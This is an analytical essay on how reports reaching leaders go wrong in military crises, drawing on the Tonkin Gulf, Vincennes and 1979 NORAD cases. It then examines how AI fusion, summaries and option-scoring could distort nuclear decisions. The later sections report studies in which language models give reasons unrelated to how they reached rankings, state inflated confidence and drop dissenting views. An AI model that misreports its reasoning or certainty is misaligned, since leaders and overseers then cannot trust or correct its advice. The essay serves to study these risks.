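North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS *Maddox* in international waters on 2 August 1964. "There is no doubting that fact," according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008). Two nights later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack, which almost certainly never took place. The main study of what went wrong is by Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The agency released Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* in 2005, and in that year and the next it declassified nearly 200 documents on the incident. The sequence on 4 August,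 in Washington time, was roughly this:

- **Morning.** An American listening post in South Vietnam warns that North Vietnamese boats may be about to attack. The destroyers then report radar contacts and a stream of torpedoes.
- **Early afternoon.** The patrol's commander, Captain John Herrick, reports that many of the contacts and torpedoes now look doubtful. He blames freak weather and "overeager sonarmen", and suggests a complete evaluation before any further action.
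- **About 4 p.m.** McNamara asks Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, whether there might have been no attack. Sharp allows "a slight possibility".
- **Before 5 p.m.** McNamara and the Joint Chiefs review the evidence and decide that the attack was real.
- **Just before midnight.** President Johnson announces retaliatory air strikes on television.

The intercepts persuaded officials to discount Herrick's doubts. The morning warning rested on messages about boats preparing for sea, but according to Hanyok the boats were salvaging two others damaged on 2 August. In a later intercept, the North Vietnamese reported that they had fired on aircraft and "sacrificed two ships". This seemed to describe the new battle but probably concerned the fight on 2 August. The wording was also uncertain, because another version of the intercept had "comrades" instead of "ships".

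The NSA sent Washington the reports that suggested an attack, but not others that showed the North Vietnamese navy occupied elsewhere. Hanyok concluded that this kept decision makers from having "the complete and objective narrative" of the night. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* describes analysts as making the intelligence "fit the claim". Hanyok thought mid-level staff at the agency did this because they wanted to support what the navy had already reported, not because anyone at the White House had ordered it.

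In *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (NSA, 2005), the agency's director of policy granted that Hanyok had strengthened the case that no attack occurred, but rejected his charge about how the agency had presented its evidence. Hanyok defended his reading in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). The two men disagreed about why the NSA's reporting was one-sided and whether it deprived officials of the truth, but neither man's argument depended on an attack having occurred.

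It isn't clear how much of Herrick's and Sharp's doubt reached Johnson before he approved the strikes. Better reporting might not have stopped him. Within days Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which Hanyok describes as a charter Johnson "had wanted" for intervening in Southeast Asia. Nothing in the gulf required a response that night, and the government set most of the deadlines. Herrick reported his doubts within hours, but the public did not see the intercepts until 41 years later.

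### USS *Vincennes*, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Captain Will Rogers fired under rules of engagement that let him defend his ship, and political leaders in Washington learned of it afterwards.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers that track and identify aircraft. The computers also saved incoming data to magnetic tape, so investigators could check the crew's memories against it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the secretary of defense approved its report, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), on 19 August. The table compares the recorded data with what the crew believed and what the Pentagon first told the public.

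| | Aegis data | Crew's belief | Washington's first account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily | Descending towards the ship | Descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots, like a fighter | About 450 knots |
| Identification signal | Civilian code | Military code, so an F-14 fighter | Electronic signs of an F-14 |
| Position | Inside the civilian air corridor | Off the centre line that airliners usually followed | Outside the corridor, by as much as 5 miles |

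The airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, at 10:17 a.m. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, it sent the same civilian code throughout the flight, and the records of a nearby American frigate, USS *Sides*, matched the tapes. By the time the *Vincennes* fired, about seven minutes after take-off, an operator had reported a military code. Fogarty's team thought he had probably picked up a signal from another aircraft still on the ground, because his equipment was set to receive signals from the airfield, not from the airliner's new position.

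After someone had called the plane an F-14, sailors read the data that followed as showing an F-14 approaching. Fogarty's report called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people under stress fit new data to what they already expect. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported the finding that the crew had misinterpreted the plane's altitude, speed and bearing. One officer took the blame for passing information to Rogers without checking it properly. The paper's *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quoted Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as saying that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed".

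The crew's beliefs were then reported to Washington as if they were the ship's data. Crowe gave the first public account within hours, and the same day President Reagan defended the shooting as a proper response, relying on information that the ship's own computers contradicted. The Pentagon began to retreat from its account when the tapes reached a navy laboratory later in July. Its spokesman backed away from the claim about the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*. The report in August, almost seven weeks after the shooting, corrected the claim about the identification signal.

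At first, suspicion fell on Aegis, which had needed a repair on 6 June. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the investigators blamed the operators. The designers deserved more blame than that, because the large display in the ship's control room did not show altitude. During the gun battle, a sailor who wanted to tell whether a plane was climbing had to read its altitude on a small screen, remember the number and compare it with the next one.

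### The false alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same picture went automatically to the Pentagon's watch floor and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

The warning system had three levels of conference call, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated it. Duty officers held a missile display conference several times a day to look at odd data. A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever called one when the senators wrote their report.

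Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, described the false alarm in a memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed that NORAD's display conflicted with the sensors. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars that should have tracked them had detected nothing, and the satellites had detected no launches. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and in under six minutes the participants had judged the warning false and seen no need to call in the president.

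By then, ten fighters had taken off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). So had the flying command post meant to carry the president in a nuclear war, though without the president or the secretary of defense. Brown wrote in his memo that nobody had ordered nuclear forces to a higher alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that crews at Minuteman missile sites received a preliminary warning, which could have happened without any change in their alert status. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, states that bombers and missiles "went on full alert", which contradicts Brown's memo.

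The attack on the screens was a training scenario, a simulated world war that engineers were using to test software and that appeared on the live display. First reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape, but after four months of tests, NORAD's commander admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Hartinger (1980) left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. Afterwards the government built a separate test site for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

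According to the documents, the November 1979 warning went no higher than senior officers, and President Carter read about it the following week. A famous story usually dated to that night comes from Robert Gates, then on the White House staff. He recalled that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning about 2,200 incoming missiles and was one minute from waking the president when the all-clear came. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits better because a faulty computer chip caused a false alarm that night between about 2:25 and 3 a.m.

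The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev also learned of the alarm and complained to Carter that neither Carter nor his defense secretary had been told. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as the start of a propaganda campaign. American officials then told NATO governments about the fighters but not about the flying command post, as shown by the cable in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979).

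Brown's account also conflicts with the headline of a later release by the National Security Archive. According to that headline, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded an "attack was underway". According to Brown's memo, everyone agreed by then that there was no attack. He was writing to reassure the president and to supply answers for Congress and the press, so his timings deserve some caution.

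Five weeks earlier, a radar on the west coast had mistaken a falling rocket body for a submarine missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, was on the call at 4 a.m. He wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) that the duty officer should "technically" have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and that the officers had considered doing so. Whether top officials heard of a possible nuclear attack depended partly on the discretion of the people on watch.

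### Sorting the errors

People often speak of such episodes as "intelligence failures" or "computer errors", which hides how differently they went wrong.

| Case | Sensors and machines | Human misreading | Selective reporting | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | Cameras could not see stored warheads or hidden missiles | The CIA judged that no warheads had arrived | Little sign of it | Days |
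| Tonkin | Radar and sonar produced false contacts | Analysts took salvage work and an old battle for a new attack | Contrary intercepts stayed at the NSA | Hours, mostly by Washington's choice |
| *Vincennes* | The flight data were correct, but the display hid the climb | Crew saw a diving fighter | An officer passed on unchecked readings | About seven minutes |
| NORAD | Test data entered the live display | Brief, if Brown is right | Allies heard a reduced account afterwards | Minutes |

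Time pressure alone does not explain these errors. The officers in the NORAD case had about as long as the crew of the *Vincennes*, yet they reached the right answer. They weren't under fire, and they could check a separate set of instruments. Officials in Washington had most of a day to consider the Gulf of Tonkin reports and still got them wrong.

### Would more automation have helped?

The *Vincennes* is the best case for automation. Software could easily have compared successive altitudes and shown "climbing" next to the track, and it could have warned that the military code came from the airfield. But when the ship's existing system matched its track of the airliner with the one from the *Sides*, it changed the plane's track number, so anyone who asked about the old number risked getting no answer or the wrong one. A machine with authority to fire would also have depended on the same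 identification, and if it had accepted the military code, it would have fired sooner.

During the Gulf of Tonkin crisis, a program that sent every intercept to Washington would have delivered the ones that analysts held back. It might also have flagged that the supposed attackers were salvaging boats at the time. It would not have corrected a bad translation, and officials looking for proof of an attack could still have picked out the messages that seemed to support one. Software trained on the real attack of 2 August might have repeated the analysts' mistake of reporting a second attack on 4 August.

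Automation had less to offer in Cuba. Image recognition could have searched the photographs faster and perhaps found more launchers, but no program could have found warheads that weren't in the pictures. A well-designed planning tool might at least have stated what the 90% referred to. Sweeney did better than that by telling the president that some missiles would survive. (Automating the blockade itself, as some theorists have imagined, would raise the separate question of delegation.)

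NORAD's automated system produced the false attack warning and sent it to the other command posts. People rejected it because they could check the satellite and radar data without going through NORAD's computers. Brown concluded that the design placed human judgment "in a position to override computer mistakes".

In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused false alarms at Strategic Air Command by randomly putting the digit 2 into messages that normally reported zero missiles. The command's display first showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Direct feeds from the sensors showed none, and NORAD told the command that it had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to start their engines. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the crews ran to their aircraft again.

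Pavel Podvig, on his blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), reconstructs these events minute by minute and concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The operators' checklists had no item for a display that made no sense. Podvig asks what would have happened if an AI system had produced a polished assessment instead of those erratic numbers. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD's officers didn't know how the system had reached its answer. But he grants that AI may differ from older computers only in degree, and he thinks the assumptions built into the procedures matter more.

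Some of the repairs after 1980 were automatic. NORAD added programs that checked whether each outgoing message matched the data behind it. It also gave its staff a screen showing the messages they were sending, which they could not see before. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor feeds before alerting crews. These changes made errors easier for people to catch, and none of them gave computers more decisions to make.

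### How often does the chain mislead a leader?

These four cases can't answer that question. Historians know them well because something went badly wrong or nearly did, and because inquiries and lawsuits over secrecy later made the records public. Crises in which accurate reports reached a president on time seldom lead to an investigation, and no one counts the airliners that Aegis crews tracked and correctly left alone. All four cases are also American, and other governments have released much less.

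Of the cases in this section, only the missile warning system has records of how it performed on ordinary days. Hart and Goldwater found that officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Over those eighteen months, officers called four threat assessment conferences, or five by the GAO's count. The system thus screened thousands of odd signals, and the few that reached senior officers were all false alarms or harmless launches.

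These figures cover signals that sensors had picked up and changes to the sensors themselves. They leave out false warnings generated by NORAD's computers and communications equipment, which matter most for automation. NORAD kept no record of how often these occurred until June 1980. Its spokesmen told the senators that they might occur two or three times a year.

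## Theory: how machines could change the reports and options that travel up

The crises that historians know best took place long before language models existed, so arguments about how modern software would change the information chain rest mainly on reasoning. That reasoning can be fairly exact, because the software would take over jobs that people in the chain already do, such as merging reports or ranking options, and some of the effects can be worked out with arithmetic.

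### Merging many sensors into one picture

Fusion software combines reports from many sensors into a single picture. It aligns their times and locations, decides which reports concern the same object, estimates where that object is heading, and labels it, for example as an "airliner" or "missile". The commander then sees one symbol on a screen instead of a dozen partial reports. Russia's Svod system appears to do this with data from drones, reconnaissance units and battlefield reports, according to *The Autonomous Conductor?*, a 2026 article from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares.

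Sensors can fill gaps in each other's coverage, but no staff can read every feed in time. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argue that software that sifts crisis data could help leaders separate signals from noise, so they misread the other side less and choose steps that calm the crisis. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from the US National Defense University, stresses continuous observation, which could keep an institution's understanding up to date.

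The danger is that the symbol hides the decisions the software made to produce it. In the airfield crisis, the software would have to decide whether the two radar tracks showed the same missiles. If it averaged them, the picture would look cleaner but would no longer show that the tracks disagreed. A shared picture also gives an adversary one target instead of many. Project Ploughshares warns that highly networked command systems are open to spoofing and data manipulation, and a false signal in the shared picture misleads everyone who uses it.

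A classifier's label deserves less trust when the thing it labels is rare. Suppose a network tracks 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile. A classifier catches 95% of the hostile contacts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it flags 9.5 hostile contacts and 49.5 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9.5 of those 59 flags are right, so a flagged contact is hostile about 16% of the time. An officer who has heard that the classifier is "95% accurate" could easily assume that a flagged contact is almost certainly hostile.

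More flags help only if they come from classifiers that make their mistakes independently.

| Reports that flag the contact | Hostile contacts flagged | Harmless contacts flagged | Chance that a flagged contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Two independent | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Three independent | 8.6 | 0.12 | 98.6% |
| Three that repeat one model's output | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

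Each independent flag multiplies the odds of hostility by 19, which is 95% divided by 5%. The odds start at 1 to 99, so three independent flags raise them to 6,859 to 99. A copied flag leaves the odds unchanged. Most real flags would fall between these two cases. If a second classifier repeated six in ten of the first one's false alarms, two flags would mean a 23% chance of hostility, compared with 78% if the flags were independent.

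Waiting for three flags would also make the system miss more hostile contacts, an average of 1.4 of the 10, compared with 0.5 for a single flag. The probability that a flagged contact is hostile also depends on how many hostile contacts there are. If there were 100 among the 1,000, as might happen in a war, a contact with one flag would have a 68% chance of being hostile. Someone has to estimate the share of contacts that are hostile before the label can be turned into a probability, and a symbol on a screen doesn't show that estimate.

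A president who receives matching reports from three agencies will not usually know whether all three used the same model. Even if they used different models, those models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Shared errors also make a second model less useful for checking the first. In the study, a model used to grade others overrated those less accurate than itself because it shared many of their mistakes.

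A second study reports an even closer match, but its measure exaggerates the similarity. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro calls them "a single oracle with noise". But two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would always miss by the same amount in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Newer models have since replaced those in Spiro's study and the first one, and neither study used sensor data. The two studies do show that coming from a different company is poor evidence that a model's view is independent. The officers who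 rejected the NORAD alarm in 1979, by contrast, had a truly separate source.

### Summaries that lose the doubt

People shorten reports at every level of the chain, and the word "probably" was the last trace of the second radar track before it too disappeared. Software could shorten reports better in some respects, because it can read the annexes that nobody has time for and its users can tell it to keep every dissent. It also has no promotion to lose. A former intelligence briefer to the vice president describes in Lawfare how officers lost their security clearances for dissent in 2025. People who have watched that happen may soften their next report, though the analysts who held back the Tonkin intercepts faced no such threat.

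*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes a different weakness in machine summaries, an "opinion smoothing problem" in which a system merges varied opinions into a single sentiment. Many systems treat the most frequent view as the most important. That may suit hotel reviews, but in an intelligence file, a single report that contradicts all the others may be the one the leader most needs.

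Researchers have measured this effect in public consultations. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 18 language models summarised the written opinions of 3,000 Americans on ten policy questions, and the summaries consistently underrepresented minority views. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found a related fault in summaries of 100 medical articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in machine summaries as in human ones, which did not differ significantly from the articles themselves. A military equivalent would be a summary that read "the neighbour's brigade fired" when the assessment was only that one radar track pointed that way.

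Machine summaries seem to preserve some expressions of doubt better than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that machine summaries of Japanese YouTube videos mostly removed conversational hedges and largely kept formal ones. If that held for military reports, the summaries reaching Washington would keep "moderate confidence" but omit a watch officer's remark that the track "looked a bit odd to me". First reports in a crisis contain many such conversational hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models tended to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty.

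None of these studies used intelligence reports, and current models may do better than the ones tested. But the CIA recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive (2026). An article in the agency's journal, CIA (2026), argues that earlier technology mostly changed what analysts received, while their product still came from human deliberation. Software that summarises and builds narratives changes the product too. In *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (2024), an outline for a seminar at the Australian National University, Sarah Logan argues that language models would worsen a shortage of information inherent in intelligence work.

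A rule could stop summarising software from dropping dissent, much as US law already protects dissent among the Joint Chiefs. It might require the software to fill a fixed space in each briefing paper with the best evidence against the paper's main judgement. The space would have to be small, because a leader with twenty minutes can't weigh forty caveats. Someone would therefore still have to choose which doubts to include.

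### Who sets the scoring rule

Machine-made options should be compared with the work of real staffs rather than an ideal one. In *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025), Brender, a retired army major who has taught planning, writes that staffs are used to producing the course of action they were told to produce, "with two throwaways". Obama made a similar complaint in 2009. The Army War College's War Room (2024) argues for an AI adviser that would replace "hastily created menus of courses of action by fatigued staff officers". The philosopher Karina Vold, whose work is summarised in Erskine and Miller's *Computer says, "war"* (2026), thinks such tools could help commanders by limiting and prioritising the possible courses of action, helping them visualise each one, and making up for tiredness and emotion.

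But software that produces fifty options has to cut them to three, so it needs a rule for scoring them. Staffs already face this problem when they compare options by hand. In a worked example in Army Chemical Review, a staff ranks two courses of action on several criteria, multiplies each rank by a weight and adds up the results. The lower total wins. With a weight of 6 on the most important criterion, the two courses tie at 18, and the staff picks A because it ranks better on that criterion. If the weight is 5 and nothing about the enemy or the forces changes, A scores 17 and B scores 16, so the staff recommends B.

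The same thing can happen to a whole list of options. The table below shows scores for six invented options in the airfield crisis. Each option has a mark out of ten for its expected effect on further attacks and another for its risk of escalation. The score is the effect mark minus a weight times the risk mark. The three options with the highest scores, in bold, go to the president.

| Option | Effect | Escalation risk | Score with weight 0.2 | Score with weight 1 |
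|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike launchers, command posts and radars | 9 | 9 | **7.2** | 0 |
| Strike the launchers only | 7 | 6 | **5.8** | 1 |
| Blockade the neighbour's ports | 6 | 5 | **5.0** | 1 |
| Send fighters and air defences to the ally | 5 | 1 | 4.8 | **4** |
| Cyberattack on the missile brigade | 5 | 2 | 4.6 | **3** |
| Fly more reconnaissance and publish the images | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | **2** |

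The president sees two strikes and a blockade if the weight is low, and three milder steps, none of them a strike, if it is high. Either list would look like a reasonable range, and the president would have no reason to suspect that three other options had scored almost as well under a different setting.

Whoever sets the weight therefore gains influence over the decision. That person might be a programmer, a contractor or an officer who configured the software a year earlier. Scale AI, which sells such systems, says in a promotional document that they run millions of simulations to find courses of action that "maximize the probability of victory". Under that rule, escalation counts against an option only to the extent that it makes victory less likely. Presidents often want something else, such as an end to the attacks without a wider war. Erskine and Miller also describe Miah Hammond-Errey's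 argument that countries relying on such systems give up some autonomy to the few American companies that control the underlying infrastructure.

A leader can in principle ask for an option that isn't on the list. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, quoted by Project Ploughshares, say this is hard once a system has presented a person with a limited set. Experiments on how people use machine advice offer some evidence of how strong that effect is.

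On the other hand, a written rule is easier to inspect than a general's instincts. A planner who dislikes the blockade can rate it lower without saying so, but anyone can read a weight of 0.2 and ask for a different one. Staffs could also show the weights at which the list of options changes. In this example, air defences replace the blockade once the weight passes 0.25, and neither strike stays on the list above 0.8. A president who saw those two thresholds would understand the choice better than one who saw three options and a recommendation.

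The marks would still be guesses. The Dupuy Institute, which studies combat with historical data, notes that US doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power, even though planners develop courses of action from such an estimate. A score of 5.8 looks more reliable than the judgements that went into it. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, cites Robert McNamara's use of body counts in Vietnam as a warning against trusting a number just because it is available.

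A rule that works well for one command can also cause trouble when all of them adopt it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave everyone worse off than separate, less precise judges would, because it fails everywhere at once. If the Joint Staff used a regional command's own software to check that command's options, the Joint Staff would probably approve them, and its approval would add little assurance.

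### Options that no officer can explain

Anyone can explain the ranking in the table, but a large neural network reaches its answer through billions of numerical settings adjusted during training, and no officer can read the reasons for the answer from them. A War on the Rocks article calls this an "AI-command dilemma". The more original a machine's strategy is, the harder it may be to understand, so commanders would be least able to check the plans that offer the most. The article compares such plans to one by Ulysses Grant that seemed alien to his fellow general William Sherman but proved decisive.

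The comparison supports being somewhat open to strange ideas. Experienced commanders also act on hunches they can't put into words, and nobody demands a full explanation. But Sherman could argue with Grant, and Grant was accountable for the outcome.

Leaders ask questions to find out what a report leaves out, as Kennedy did with General Sweeney in 1962. Suppose the president in the airfield crisis asks why the second option ranks above the third, and the planner can say only that the system scored it higher. The president can accept or reject the option but can't safely change it, because taking one launcher off the target list might make little difference or might cause the whole plan to fail.

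Trinkunas and Lin add that there have been too few nuclear crises to train such systems on real events. Developers may have to supplement the record with data from simulations and wargames, which introduces other errors. An experienced adviser also has few real cases to draw on, but can at least say which ones shaped the advice.

The problem continues after the decision, because other states and a country's own citizens expect a government to justify going to war. Erskine and Miller argue that if an opaque system played a dominant part, the government might be unable to explain its decision adequately or even fully understand it. They cite the British inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of a state re-examining its reasons. Such an inquiry depends on the minutes and memos officials write as they deliberate. In an article they summarise, Logan expects AI to replace some of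 that record with uncertainty, and suggests borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, which can assign responsibility without complete documents. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body whose designated members would take responsibility for decisions that nobody could otherwise trace to a person.

A language model will give reasons for its ranking when asked, but those reasons may have little to do with how it produced the ranking. Its stated confidence may also be a poor guide to the quality of the reasons. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

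A more useful test is possible with a software system but not with a general. Staff can delete the first radar track, run the system again and see whether its ranking of the options changes. They can repeat this for each assumption and tell the president which ones would have to be false for the advice to be wrong. The test doesn't explain the system's reasoning, and staff would need time, a stable version of the software and some idea of which assumptions to vary.

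### How small errors compound

In practice these mechanisms would combine, because the output of one system would become the input of the next. Shanahan (2025), a retired air force general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that seemingly minor errors could then have disproportionate effects further up. He worries more about AI in ordinary intelligence and planning systems that feed into nuclear decisions indirectly than about a machine with launch authority, which he considers a well-understood danger and relatively easy to prohibit.

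Errors can accumulate when systems are connected. If five systems in a row each handle 95% of cases correctly, and nobody corrects errors along the way, all five are right in only 77% of cases. A user who knows that each system is 95% reliable may expect the whole chain to be much more reliable than that.

The airfield crisis shows how an error in a report can also become an error in the options. The scores in the table assume that the neighbour fired the missiles. Suppose the fusion software's best estimate is a 70% chance that it did, and a summariser turns that into "the neighbour fired". Four of the six options are aimed at the neighbour, so their expected effect is only 70% of the mark in the table. With the weight at 0.2, this correction lowers the wider strike from 7.2 to 4.5 and the launcher strike from 5.8 to 3.7. Sending air defences, which would work against missiles from either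 source, stays at 4.8 and moves from fourth place to first. Leaving out the probability has kept the best option from reaching the president, although each system did roughly what its makers intended.

AI can also make one assessment look like several independent ones. An analyst uses a model to draft an assessment, another agency's model uses it as a source, and the second agency then appears to agree with the first analyst. In this way, three reports can repeat one output, as in the last row of the first table. Shanahan notes that decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their view of a situation. He wants national security leaders to require, at a minimum, explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to assessments that support nuclear courses of action. Readers could then ask whether two reports relied on the same model, but disclosure would not show whether different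 models had made the same mistake.

Erskine and Miller also expect the opposite problem. The US intelligence community has 18 organisations, many of which cooperate badly, and each may adopt its own AI systems. A president might then receive several conflicting machine-made assessments during a crisis, or a single one reduced to what they have in common. In Jost's terms, AI would reinforce a siloed system. Conflicting assessments would at least warn the president that something was uncertain.

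The 77% figure assumes that errors pass through every stage uncorrected. If people or software caught four in five errors at each stage, each stage would be right 99% of the time and the whole chain 95%. The repairs to NORAD's system after 1980 were checks of this kind. A connected chain can therefore still be reliable, but that depends heavily on whether anyone can recognise an error and has time to act on it. Shanahan doubts that officials would have that time in a real crisis. He also notes that no current model or simulation captures the full complexity of the American nuclear command system, so nobody can calculate the true figure in advance.

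### Forecasts and the sense of risk

Governments use forecasting to estimate how likely an event is. They use foresight, which includes scenario planning, to imagine a range of events so that leaders are less surprised, without claiming how likely each one is. A language model can write hundreds of detailed scenarios and attach a percentage to each, which blurs the two methods. Some writing on nuclear crises calls the result "synthetic foresight" and argues that it could distort leaders' sense of risk.

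Repeated simulations could make an unlikely disaster seem normal. Suppose a planning tool simulates the airfield crisis 200 times, and the neighbour fires again in 160 of the runs. A slide then shows "80%". That is the share of simulated runs, and it equals the real probability only if the tool generates each kind of outcome as often as it would really happen. Nobody can check this for a crisis that has never happened. Officials who see the same nuclear exchange in exercise after exercise may also begin to plan as though it were likely, even if nobody has claimed that it is.

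Machines could also make officials falsely certain about what the other side intends. A missile unit that leaves its base may be preparing to attack, hiding from an attack, or taking part in an annual exercise. If a display reads "hostile intent: 74%", an official who argues for one of the other two explanations may have nothing as precise to offer.

The third concern is that rivals' systems could react to each other in a loop. Suppose one side's system estimates a 10% chance of attack and assumes that the other side's missiles are three times as likely to move before an attack as at other times. When it detects a movement, its estimate rises to 25%, and its own side's forces disperse as a precaution. The rival's system classifies the dispersal as a threat, and the rival moves more missiles, which raises the first system's estimate to 50%. Another round raises it to 75%, though neither government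 has decided to attack. The mistake is to count the second and third movements as fresh evidence when they were reactions to the first side's precautions. Software could in principle allow for this, but it would need information about how the other side interprets what it sees.

People made all these mistakes before computers, when planners already used vivid scenarios and leaders already misread defensive moves. Supporters of the argument therefore have to show that machine-made forecasts make the mistakes more frequent or harder to correct, and so far they rely mostly on imagined crises. Measurements of how language models behave in simulated crises provide more direct evidence.

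### Whether better information supports restraint

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, by Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, says that most warnings about AI and escalation overlook how information can help keep the peace. It treats deterrence as bargaining, in which rivals use threats and commitments to influence each other's estimates of what a war would cost. The less each side knows about the other's strength and resolve, the harder it becomes to encourage restraint. If algorithms reduce that uncertainty, the authors argue, they are likely to support deterrence.

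They also doubt that software would be too quick to conclude that war is coming. Wars are rare, and states often send out extra reconnaissance aircraft, so a system that has learned from past deployments should treat a new one as routine. The base-rate argument from the classifier example favours calm here, because a single suspicious sign is weak evidence of a rare event.

Whether it works depends on what the system was trained on. War is rare in the historical record but common in wargames, because designers often build the games so that players have to face it. If developers fill gaps in the record with simulated crises, as Trinkunas and Lin expect they may have to, the system could come to treat war as an ordinary next step. A system trained only on the historical record might instead dismiss the signs of a real surprise attack.

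Jensen and his colleagues say their claim depends on algorithms reducing uncertainty. An officer who takes a flagged contact to be 95% certain, when the right figure is 16%, feels surer but is no better informed. The bargaining argument applies only if leaders really know more, and it would count against software that just made them feel sure. It is also stronger if both sides have accurate information, and Trinkunas and Lin point out that armed forces have an incentive to spoil the data their rivals' systems depend on.

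CSIS tested part of its case in wargames, but the games varied what players knew about a rival's AI and did not give them a machine-made picture of the crisis. CSIS accepts that nuclear states could still "inadvertently code their way to Armageddon". *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 essay, suggests another route to restraint, in which leaders who know the risks of AI become more careful about where they let algorithms replace people, including in early warning. Leaders would then need to know which of their information came from a machine, and Shanahan fears they do not.

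## Theory: how speed and delegation change what is left for the leader to decide

A leader can have an accurate picture of a crisis and still lack the time to act on it. Suppose that on the second night of the airfield crisis, cruise missiles fly in so low that the base's radar picks them up only a minute before they hit. The base needs most of that minute to shoot them down, so it can't wait the ten minutes it would take to ask the president.

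| Step in asking the president | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The air-defence battery reports to its headquarters | 1 |
| The Pentagon's watch floor sets up a call | 4 |
| Officers brief the president | 2 |
| The president asks a question and decides | 2 |
| The order travels back to the battery | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** |

The figures are invented, and a real call could easily take longer. Faster software would not close the gap, because the briefing and the decision would still take four minutes even if machines made the first, second and last steps instant. The only other remedy is to detect the missiles sooner. A typical cruise missile covers about 15 kilometres in one minute and 150 in ten, so the base would need sensors that reliably spot low-flying missiles 150 kilometres away.

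The president therefore makes the real decision earlier, in the rules of engagement. These might state what counts as a hostile object, in which airspace the battery may fire, how many interceptors it may use and when the permission lapses. With each clause, the president settles a question that would otherwise have come up that night, but does so without knowing what will appear on the radar. The president may see the clause only as a line in an annex.

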